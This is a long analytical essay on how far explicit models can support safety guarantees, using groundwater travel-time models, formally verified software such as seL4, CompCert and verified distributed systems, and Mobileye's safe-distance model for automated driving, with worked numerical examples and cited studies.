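Data can refute a groundwater model but never establish it, and the same is true of Newtonian mechanics and the error bounds of robust control. Nearly all real systems are also open, including bridges, and engineers build bridges that stand. If groundwater models deserve less trust than bridge designs, it is probably because models that fit the data equally well can make different predictions about something important, and it may take a lifetime to find out which one was right.

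### Two aquifers with the same water levels

Suppose an aquifer runs from a ridge to a river L metres away. Rain recharges it evenly at a rate of R metres of water a year. Its transmissivity, T, measures how easily its whole thickness carries water. In a steady state, all the rain that seeps in between the ridge and a point x metres away has to flow past that point, so the flow per metre of width is Rx. By Darcy's law the flow is also T times the slope of the water level. The slope is therefore (R/T)x, and summing it from the river back to x gives

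height of the water above the river = (R/2T) × (L² − x²).

This formula depends only on the ratio of R to T, so doubling both leaves the water level in every well unchanged, however many wells there are.

The speed of the water does change. It is the flow, Rx, divided by nb, where b is the aquifer's thickness and n its porosity, the share of its volume through which water can move. A contaminant that starts x₀ metres from the ridge and moves with the water reaches the river after

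time = (nb/R) × ln(L/x₀).

T does not appear here, so doubling both R and T halves the travel time. The table compares two aquifers, each 2,000 metres long and 20 metres thick, with a porosity of 0.25 and a landfill 500 metres from the ridge.

| | Slow aquifer | Fast aquifer |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge (metres a year) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Transmissivity (square metres a year) | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Water level at the ridge, above the river | 5 m | 5 m |
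| Water level halfway to the river | 3.75 m | 3.75 m |
| Travel time from the landfill to the river | 69 years | 35 years |

If the specification is that nothing from the landfill may reach the river within 50 years, the site is safe according to one model and unsafe according to the other, and data from a hundred more wells would not show which is right.

Other kinds of measurement would tell the two aquifers apart. Each metre of riverbank receives 200 cubic metres of groundwater a year from the slow aquifer and 400 from the fast one, so an engineer could measure how much water the river gains. Or she could pump a well and measure how far the water falls around it, which depends on T but not on R. She doesn't need an exact figure for the recharge, because the site meets the specification as long as it is below about 0.14 metres a year. So far the example favours those who defend explicit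 models, because the equations show which measurements would answer the question that the water levels leave open.

All this assumes that the structure is right. Suppose a layer of gravel at the base makes up a tenth of the aquifer's thickness and carries half the flow. With the same porosity, water in the gravel moves five times as fast as the average, and in the slow aquifer a contaminant that enters the gravel below the landfill reaches the river in 14 years. The water levels, recharge and total transmissivity are unchanged, so the measurements just described would not reveal the gravel. Somebody would have to drill into it, or suspect it and trace the water directly. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing* that a detailed description of how the ground varies may matter for travel times but much less for water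 levels.

Adding the gravel makes the model harder to test. A more realistic model contains more quantities that somebody has to determine, a problem Oreskes calls the complexity paradox. The gravel adds two, its thickness and its share of the flow, and the water levels can't be used to determine either.

### How forecasts turned out

The argument would matter less if groundwater forecasts usually came true. *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (Konikow and Bredehoeft, 1992) uses the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and the upper Coachella Valley in California to illustrate that calibration does not identify a unique model. Because the three cases serve as illustrations of that point, they provide little evidence of how often models fail.

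Post-audits, which compare a forecast with what happened years later, are better evidence. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits, in which none of the models had predicted accurately. The errors typically came from a wrong conception of the aquifer and from changes the modellers had not anticipated, such as in climate. Several models also relied on records too short to show the natural range of conditions. But the review covered only five published case studies, which were not a random sample. The same cases also recur in this literature. The Coachella Valley, for example, is one of the three illustrations from 1992 and the subject of a post-audit that Oreskes and colleagues cite.

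A forecast can also be inaccurate because of mistaken assumptions about how much water people use. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, found that a forecast of water-level changes was biased, and that a large error in the assumed pumping could account for the bias. But the forecast's largest errors were not in the places where the pumping figures were furthest off, so the model probably had other faults too. Konikow suggested that it treated a three-dimensional problem as two-dimensional or ignored the sinking of the land.

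Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, estimated how often new data invalidate the prevailing conception of a groundwater system. He called these cases surprises and put the rate at 20–30% of model analyses, though he described his data as limited. Voss, in *The future of hydrogeology*, an editorial in the same issue, observed that modellers generally use all the existing data to build a complex model and rarely check it against new data. This makes a better estimate hard to obtain, because any estimate depends on which models have been revisited, and the true rate could be higher or lower. The National Academies, writing about the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, noted that new test wells frequently bring surprises and that experienced hydrogeologists expect them.

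If a quarter is even roughly right, the chance of a bad model is 25 times the 1% in the earlier illustration, and the risk from a wrong model grows in proportion. Modellers commonly guard against this either by working with several conceptions at once and dropping those that new data refute, or by adopting whichever conception gives the largest impact, which resembles a sound over-approximation. Enemark and colleagues reviewed 59 studies that used several conceptions and report that, according to several researchers, nobody can in practice list every plausible one. The worst case, too, comes only from conceptions that someone has thought of, so neither method protects against gravel that nobody suspects.

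### Validation as fitness for a purpose

Andréassian (2023), in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, recounts a 1992 reply to Konikow and Bredehoeft by the French hydrogeologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues. De Marsily's group thought it pointless to question the conservation of mass, or Darcy's law in the great majority of cases. The parameters and geometry remain uncertain, but the group argued that testing a model on data not used in calibration raises confidence in both. Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that post-audits were useful but insisted that calling a model "valid" misleads the public, so the dispute was more about terminology than about what modellers should do.

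The worry about the public is a version of the false-confidence claim, and American agencies acted on it. The USGS's *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) told staff to use terms such as "history matching" instead, but conceded that new terms do not change how much confidence a model deserves. According to Nordstrom, the Environmental Protection Agency later replaced "validation" with "evaluation". Neither change is evidence of what the public believed. Nordstrom's remarks about incentives are more telling, because waste agencies paid consultants to validate models, and he doubts that a consultant paid to do so would report that validation was impossible.

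*Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) ties validity to a model's intended use, as NASA's standard does, and so avoids the question of whether the model is true. Before testing, the modeller states the model's purpose, context and performance requirements, and the model is valid if it meets those requirements. A model with the wrong mechanism can pass, and a model needs to be validated again if its context changes. The philosopher Wendy Parker similarly argues that evidence never supports a model as such, only the hypothesis that it is adequate for a particular purpose. A good fit to data supports that hypothesis only if there is reason to think that a model that fits those data will also serve that purpose.

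In the landfill example, a match with the wells is good evidence that the model will correctly predict next year's water levels if nothing changes, but it doesn't show whether the travel time is 69 years or 35. Nor is it good evidence that the model will correctly predict the levels after a large new well starts pumping, because the resulting fall depends on T.

Modellers can design tests that more closely resemble a model's intended use. In 1986 the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed calibrating river-flow models on wet years and testing them on dry ones, or calibrating them in one river basin and testing them in a neighbouring one. Years later he told Andréassian that he had expected modellers to avoid these tests because they knew their models would fail.

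Rykiel and Parker defend the claim that a model can be shown to be adequate for its use. Neither defends the claim that Oreskes and colleagues attacked in 1994, that anyone can show a model to be true. Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated the appeal to adequacy, and objected in a note that if "adequate" means good enough to comply with regulations, somebody still has to ask whether the regulations are adequate. But a guarantee needs only an adequate model, so adequacy is the right test of a model when judging the relocation objection. The 1994 argument then leaves open the empirical question of whether anybody has shown that a given model is adequate for a given use.

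A model of a nuclear repository probably can't be validated, because it is meant to cover at least 10,000 years and no test can last that long. Scientists who worked on the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada replied that they could test the component models separately. Nordstrom answers that those tests are also far too short, and that the components affect one another in ways that don't show up when each is tested alone. Watching the repository itself would take just as long, which leaves little to compare the model with when judging the no-gain claim. The practical alternative is a design that depends less on the model, such as one with a longer-lasting container.

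Contaminant from the landfill would move slowly enough for a run-time monitor to be useful. A monitoring well 1,000 metres from the ridge, if it reached down into any gravel, would detect the contaminant after 35 years in the slow aquifer and after 17 in the fast one. The contaminant would then take as long again to reach the river, so detection earlier than the model predicted would show that the model was wrong while there was still time to pump out the polluted water.

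### A better record in climate projection

Some physical models of open systems have forecast well. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global average surface temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures observed afterwards. The projected warming was consistent with observations in 10 of the 17. A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because the modellers misjudged future emissions, so the researchers also compared the amount of warming relative to the change in its drivers, such as greenhouse gases. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

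This is much like Konikow's correction for pumping, but it removed more of the discrepancy. The result is strong evidence against any general claim that models of open systems cannot predict. It does not carry over directly to groundwater, because local errors can cancel out in a global average, while a landfill's safety may depend on one layer of gravel. The corrected score is also narrower than the original, since it measures how good a projection would have been given the emissions that actually occurred. A guarantee must also cover future emissions or pumping, or be explicitly limited to a certain range of them.

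### Whether the argument applies to learned predictors

Oreskes and colleagues remarked in passing that many artificial intelligence models can't be verified either, and their premises do apply to these models. A neural network trained on past water levels may omit something important, many different networks fit the same record, and a good fit doesn't prove that any of them is right. Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, describe a long tradition of black-box models, which fit the observations without describing the mechanism and can still be useful for prediction. One example is a 1945 rule for the average number of branches in a river network. Rykiel's test of performance uses only a model's output, so it applies to black-box models in the same way as to physical ones.

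At the landfill, a network trained only on water levels has no travel times to learn from, and collecting examples could take decades. The explicit model does give a travel time. It may be wrong by a factor of two, but R and T are properties of the ground that an engineer can measure at the river or at a pumped well. The weights of an ordinary network don't correspond to anything she could measure separately. In both cases, more than one model fits the data, but she can narrow the choice of explicit models by checking their parts.

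She can do this only for parts that are in the model. If nobody has thought of the gravel, measuring R and T more precisely makes the wrong answer look more exact. A network trained on tracer tests from many aquifers, some with hidden gravel, might then give a better warning if this aquifer resembled those in its training data.

How much the explicit structure helps also depends on how often the outcome can be observed. Oreskes writes that successful prediction in science has mostly been limited to short, repetitive processes with few variables, and that even there it usually came after scientists had corrected for earlier failures. In fields such as meteorology, where forecasts are scored every day, people can come to trust a black box because of its record. The outcome at a landfill is observed once, after several decades, so the people who license it must rely on the equations and on whatever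 they can measure in the ground.

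## Verified software: where faults turn up after the proof

Unlike hydrologists, programmers write the thing that their model describes, and they can run it millions of times before anyone depends on it. If moving the burden from the system to the model ever helps, it should help here. Researchers have also tested several programs that had already been proved correct, so there is evidence about what still goes wrong after a proof.

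### What a proof about a program covers

To prove something about a program, people first give each kind of instruction a precise mathematical meaning. They then write a specification of what the program should do and prove that it does so on every possible input. In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof assistant checks every step. The explicit model is the mathematical account of the programming language and the processor, together with assumptions about anything else the program uses, such as a disk or a network.

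Testing can't cover every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 10²⁵ years. The 3/N rule gives little assurance against an attacker, who will look for the rare input that fails.

A well-known verified program is the microkernel seL4. A microkernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges and protects programs from one another. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and that its proof has about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more. The developers publish a list of the assumptions they make, *What the Proofs Assume*.

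| Subject | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines put the kernel into a proper starting state |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, so they don't affect the kernel's behaviour |
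| The kernel's own use of memory | The developers, who worked out the necessary conditions by hand, did not miss one |
| Devices that access memory directly | They are absent or do not misbehave, so somebody has to verify their drivers |
| Leaks of information | The model includes every channel through which a secret could leak |

The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. A program can sometimes learn a secret from how long an operation takes, and the proof does not cover timing. Only the proof of confidentiality depends on this assumption, so the error limits that guarantee in a known way and leaves the others intact. The developers used to assume that the compiler, which turns C code into processor instructions, was correct, but on some processors automatic tools now check its output against the C code.

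seL4 argues that such a list shrinks what people have to trust from many thousands of lines to a few small pieces. This is fair for the 1,540 or so lines of assembly and boot code. It is less convincing for the hardware, which takes up one row of the table but is far more complicated than the kernel. The list is also about the proof's conditions, not its subject, and the project's overview of its proofs concedes that users may expect things of seL4 that no proved property captures.

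### The dispute of the 1980s

In October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. The people assessing the report doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, used the incident to argue that proofs of programs leave out what matters most. Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but a proof would probably not have helped. It would have shown only that the program met its specification, and both would have been based on the same model of the sky, which omitted the moon.

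According to Smith, logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model but no theory of how a model relates to the world. He therefore wanted computer scientists to call their results proofs of "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions rather than proofs of correctness. Even a program that is consistent with its specification may be of little use. Suppose the specification asks for two numbers whose product is a given number. A program that is given 14 and returns 1 and 14 satisfies it, although the user wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer rules out 1, the next version may return −1 and −14.

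Smith thought that attempting a proof was useful because it forces people to spell out the model, which exposes bugs. But he held that people come to trust a program mainly by using it, and that a proof can supplement this experience but never replace it. John McCarthy, a pioneer of the field, was more hopeful and wrote in a memo that the goal of program verification was to eliminate testing on individual cases (McCarthy, 1989).

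The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that the goal was impossible. He said that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but that no deduction can guarantee the physical effects of a program running on a machine. Ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complained that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised such a guarantee.

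The logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the matter in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), where he quoted Hoare's claim that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. A reader pointed out that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the phrase was ambiguous. Fetzer is right if it refers to the physical environment, and Hoare is right if it refers to a mathematical model of the environment, but then the result is useful only to the extent that the model fits the real environment.

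Ladkin (2019) gives a much shorter answer in *Fetzer*, an email to a system-safety mailing list. If the specification is always true, a one-step proof shows that any program meets it, so verification is plainly possible. This refutes Fetzer's claim taken literally, but it also shows how little a proof can be worth. The same thing has happened by accident in a real system.

The two sides ended up closer than the letters suggest. Fetzer maintained in an online post that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter against him, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is almost exactly what Smith had argued. Both sides therefore accepted the mild version of the relocation objection, that guarantees are conditional, but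 they could not settle by argument how often or where the conditions fail.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with a tool that generates random C programs. The tool avoids constructions whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so each program should give the same output whichever compiler is used. If the output from one compiler differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong.

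"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) covers 325 bugs reported to the teams behind 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developer, Xavier Leroy, had proved that its translation preserves a program's meaning.

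Six of the bugs in CompCert were silent mistranslations by its front end, which processes the C text before the main translation and which the proof did not cover. In one case, the translated program compared −1 with a value that is always 0 or 1 and got the wrong answer, as happens when a computer reads −1 as an unsigned number of about 4.3 billion. Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One kind of instruction can hold only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, but the model omitted this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so this error did not go unnoticed.

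All the other compilers had bugs in their middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, but CompCert's verified middle stages had none. Leroy then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports. In early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which the tool could find no mistranslation, even after about six years of processor time.

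The proof may not fully explain CompCert's results. CompCert optimizes only lightly, which leaves fewer opportunities for bugs, and the random programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion. On the other hand, comparing outputs tests the proof, the models of C and the processor, and the unverified code together. Regehr, one of Yang's co-authors, later explained in a blog post that anyone who wants more confidence in CompCert must either check the formal models of C and the processor in detail or run comparisons of this kind.

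### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, which may keep copies of the same data and must keep them consistent even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three that had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, the intricate rules the computers use to coordinate, although they looked for protocol bugs in particular during more than eight months of work. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs.

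Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Chapar relied on the network to deliver every message exactly once, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. A single lost message could keep a server's users from ever seeing an update. Verdi discarded its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another of Verdi's bugs was in code that came directly from the proof. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping the first one catch up. The function's logic was correct, but the model had no limit on memory.

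Two bugs were in specifications. In Chapar, a check on a client program repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so the check always succeeded, much like Ladkin's trivial specification. IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that ensures this, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the exactly-once requirement part of the property they were proving. The last three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

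| Where the fault lay | CompCert | IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar |
|---|---|---|
| Logic that the proof covers | none found | none found |
| Unverified code around it | 6 | 10 |
| A limit missing from the model | 2 | 1 |
| Specification | none found | 2 |
| Verification tools | none found | 3 |

The table leaves out a handful of crashes in CompCert. The faults lay outside the proofs, as they must if the proofs are sound, but it is more informative that they lay in so few places. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the parts that connect verified code to everything else are typically a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of what the proofs rely on without verification. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its shim layer.

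Ordinary testing could reach most of these places. The researchers built a toolkit that repeats messages, interrupts writes to the disk and disables pieces of the program to test whether the specification rules out the altered version. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so the figure is weak evidence of how many unknown ones it would catch. They also studied only three research prototypes and did not look for bugs in operating systems or hardware.

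More can go wrong if developers prove the design but not the code. Verdi implements the Raft protocol, which has its own formal specification. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a post by the software-testing vendor Antithesis, describes faults in other implementations of Raft, whose code nobody had proved. It concludes that such code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions.

This evidence weakens both McCarthy's hope of eliminating tests and the claim that nothing is gained. Yang's group found hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM after developers had tested them for years, many in compiler stages where the group found none in CompCert. In the verified systems, testers can concentrate on the few hundred lines at the edge of the proof.

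### Attacks on verified vehicles

Random tests don't show how a program withstands deliberate attack. To test this, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had professional security testers attack several vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber-Military Systems (HACMS) programme, before and after researchers rebuilt the vehicles' software with the help of proofs. For each attack, the testers had six weeks, the full documentation and the source code.

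Fisher and colleagues report that the testers found serious weaknesses in every original vehicle. They took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved that it was free of memory errors, which attackers often exploit, and that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. This time the testers could not break in. Part of the improvement came simply from adding security, though, because the original quadcopter had none, and requiring credentials would probably have prevented the first takeover even without the proofs.

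The second round was a better test of a proof. The researchers used seL4 to separate the security-critical software from a camera program running on Linux, an ordinary unverified operating system. They gave the testers full control of the Linux part from the start, both on the quadcopter and on a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The testers could not break out of the Linux part or disrupt either vehicle. In one flight they destroyed the quadcopter's camera software, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working. The researchers had verified only part of the code, and that part kept the damage from spreading.

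The rules prevented the testers from challenging several of seL4's listed assumptions. They could not touch the vehicles or attack the hardware, which the programme assumed was correct. The proofs also covered only messages that reached the quadcopter, so they did not address radio jamming. In the last phase, the researchers therefore added a verified monitor that overrides all other commands if the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. The monitor worked even when the malware came from a dishonest mechanic or was already inside a new camera.

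### Why software is a favourable case

A chip's manufacturer builds it to match a published description, and a chip that behaves differently is defective. If a model of the processor omits the limit on a number's size, someone can find it in that description, but there is no such reference for the gravel under a landfill. Digital circuits also tolerate small physical errors, because a slightly low voltage still counts as a 1. Since all copies of a program are identical, a test of one is evidence about the rest.

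Barwise drew much the same boundary in 1989. He thought that models of computers were better than most models in applied mathematics, but that modelling a computer's users and surroundings was harder than modelling the solar system. The moon over Greenland is part of those surroundings. Proving that a helicopter ignores forged commands requires a model of commands, which its designers define themselves, but proving that it never hits a power line would require a model of everything near its path and of how well its sensors can detect those things.

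Only two of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in specifications, yet Leveson writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. The difference may be that the distributed systems only had to handle data correctly, which their developers could define precisely. Accidents usually involve machines that act on the physical world, where it is much harder to state what would be safe. Security is closer to the data-handling problem, and ARIA, a British agency that funds research on provably safe AI, has turned its programme towards cybersecurity.

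### When AI writes the code and the proof

Proofs have taken too much work for most software, but AI is changing that. A proof assistant checks each step the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it, so proofs that pass are equally reliable. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an AI-assisted tool that verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data. In another project, AI agents turned written descriptions of 20 network message formats into formal specifications, from which a verified tool generated the code.

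As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the bottleneck. Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every repeated number, giving 1, 3, 4. If the same AI system writes both the program and the specification, it may misread the request in the same way twice, and the proof will still succeed. Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

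Experts can miss errors in a specification too. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required the result to include every common element.

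An automated check caught this by a method similar to the one that exposed the gap in IronFleet. It takes an input with a known correct output, changes the output, and measures how often the specification rejects the altered version. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3. GPT-4's specification rejects the wrong outputs 2, 3, 4 and 2, 2, 3 but accepts 2 alone and the empty list, so it scores 50%. The corrected version rejects all four. Across the whole evaluation, the check found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. However, it can only find gaps that the altered outputs expose, and someone still has to supply the correct outputs.

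Another approach is to ask the user, but only about cases where the answer matters. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and has the user pick the correct one. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on short, self-contained functions, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Lahiri considers it an open problem what a specification should look like for software that reacts to unpredictable events or for a machine-learning system.

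## Automated driving: a formal model of safe distance against miles driven

A driverless car shares the road with people whose behaviour nobody can specify in advance. Its developers can argue that it is safe by proving that it keeps a safe distance in a model of traffic, or by counting how often it crashes over many millions of miles. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a well-known proof in 2017. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published crash counts covering more than 270 million miles.

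### A rule for following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Mobileye's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. RSS covers cutting in, right of way, blocked views and evasive action. Its simplest rule is about not hitting the car in front.

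In the worst case, the front car brakes hard without warning. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes. To be safe it needs a gap of at least

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the most that the rear car will accelerate during it. After that the rear car brakes at b or harder, while the front car never brakes harder than B. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. (If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.)

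Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres before it brakes and about 120.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 56.25 metres to stop. The safe gap is therefore about 79 metres.

The proof is by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the gap becomes too small, it must respond within ρ seconds and brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula ensures that no collision happens before then, so the next episode also begins from a safe distance. With several cars nearby, the automated car calculates a limit for each one and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof of the rule for distances along the lane, so there is little reason to doubt the mathematics.

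### A guarantee about blame

RSS guarantees that a car will never be responsible for a crash. Under its definition, road users are responsible if they failed to respond properly to a dangerous situation. If everyone always responded properly, there would be no collisions. The car can still be hit through no fault of its own, because a car surrounded by others on a freeway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The only way to rule this out is to stay off the road.

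Some crashes have no responsible party. Suppose an automated car is following another car at a safe distance. The car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the automated car hits that vehicle. RSS lets the automated car assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. That driver broke that rule but was not in the collision.

The guarantee about blame can also hold when the formula's assumption is false. If the front car in the example can brake at 10 m/s², its stopping distance is 45 metres and the gap needed is about 90 metres. A car that keeps 79 metres is then 11 metres too close, even though its proof is correct. In the worst case it hits the front car at about 34 km/h. Under the definitions, the front driver is still responsible, because proper behaviour includes not braking harder than B. If the driver braked that hard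 to avoid a child, a court might well disagree. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their definitions to match how people interpret the law, so such a mismatch would be an error in the specification as well as in a parameter.

The crash isn't certain, because the formula assumes the worst case for every variable at once. If the rear car brakes at 4.5 m/s² instead of the minimum of 4, it stops in time. The proof no longer applies once the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², but the margin left by the other assumptions often prevents a crash.

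### How much each assumption matters

The rule assumes that other drivers respect the limit on braking and do not reverse into the car behind. It also assumes that vehicles and pedestrians hidden from view do not move unreasonably fast. The road must have enough grip for the automated car to brake at b. The car must also have accurate information about the position, speed and lane of everything relevant.

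The table shows how the required gap changes when one assumption in the example is wrong.

| What is different from the example | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| The front car is travelling at 27 m/s, not 30 | 90 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 103 m |
| The automated car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 119 m |
| The "moving car" ahead is a stationary object | 135 m |

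A shortfall of 1 m/s² in the car's own braking matters more than an excess of 2 m/s² in the other car's. This helps the case for explicit models, because a manufacturer can test its own brakes on a track as often as it likes. If the car could reliably brake at 7 m/s², the required gap would fall to about 28 metres. But braking also depends on the road surface. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different values for wet roads, ice and snow, which help only if the car detects the surface before it needs to brake.

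The front car's braking is harder to determine because the automated car cannot inspect the other car's tyres. A designer could avoid the problem by assuming that every car ahead can stop instantly. This would be a sound over-approximation of braking, but it requires a gap of 135 metres at this speed. If cars are five metres long, a lane could then carry about 770 cars an hour, compared with about 1,280 at 79 metres. Even 79 metres is much more than the gap on busy freeways, where drivers commonly leave less than 45.

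Sometimes a more cautious assumption adds much less to the safe distance. For a pedestrian standing by a residential road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and both acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², which gives a safety margin of 50 centimetres. They mention that Usain Bolt's estimated acceleration is 3.09 m/s². Assuming that the pedestrian accelerates this fast would increase the margin to only about one metre.

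*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, cites a study that calibrated RSS for car-following using recordings of everyday driving. Such recordings are good evidence of how drivers usually behave, but B is a braking limit that drivers should almost never exceed. If none of 3,000 recorded emergency stops exceeded 8 m/s², the 3/N rule would still allow a true rate of about one in 1,000, and that bound would apply only to similar roads and vehicles. Calibration can therefore make the car drive more naturally without showing that its limits are safe.

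### Who decides what is reasonable

Data can show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but not what frequency is acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters. The engineering association IEEE has since published IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions in such models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) discusses whether a car should allow for a pedestrian who might jump into the road at any moment, or only for what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. The standard takes the second approach. It sets out a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that must be considered in a safety model, along with methods to help check that they have been.

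This makes it harder to leave out an assumption by accident, but someone still has to choose the numbers. IEEE (2022) published a review of measurements of how road users move alongside the standard. IEEE (2024) added guidance on choosing values for a particular situation, updating them as the situation develops, and validating the choice by analysing the model's output. An amendment later extended the minimum set to foreseeable scenarios.

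The standard thus openly addresses part of the burden that the relocation objection describes. A regulator can dispute a written limit of 8 m/s² before anyone is hurt, which is hard to do with an assumption implicit in a network's weights. But deciding what is "reasonably foreseeable" is partly a judgment about which risks society should accept, which traffic data cannot settle.

### Why perception is the hard part

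The example assumes that there is a car 79 metres ahead travelling at 30 metres per second. A real automated car has to work this out from its sensors, usually with trained neural networks. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides a car's world model into a domain model, which describes how things move and includes the physics of braking, and a local model, which describes what is currently around the car. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and use it in a conventional program that blocks unsafe actions. But if the local model is missing a pedestrian, the program will not stop the car from driving into them.

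Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of RSS in particular, because RSS checks the main system's actions against that system's own picture of the road. Proving the distance rule does not correct errors in that picture.

An Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, its laser sensor, or lidar, classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Because the label kept changing, the system never worked out a path for her. Detecting her would not have been enough for a rule like RSS, which needs a position and a speed.

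Small measurement errors can also have large consequences. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is five metres to the side. Five metres is only about 3% of the distance, so a sensing system could score well on average accuracy and still confuse the two cases.

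They nevertheless thought about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could validate sensing, even for a target of one fatal failure in a billion hours. Their plan relies on at least two independent subsystems detecting each object. If each subsystem fails in one hour out of 30,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/N rule, about 90,000 hours without a failure would be enough to support that rate for each subsystem.

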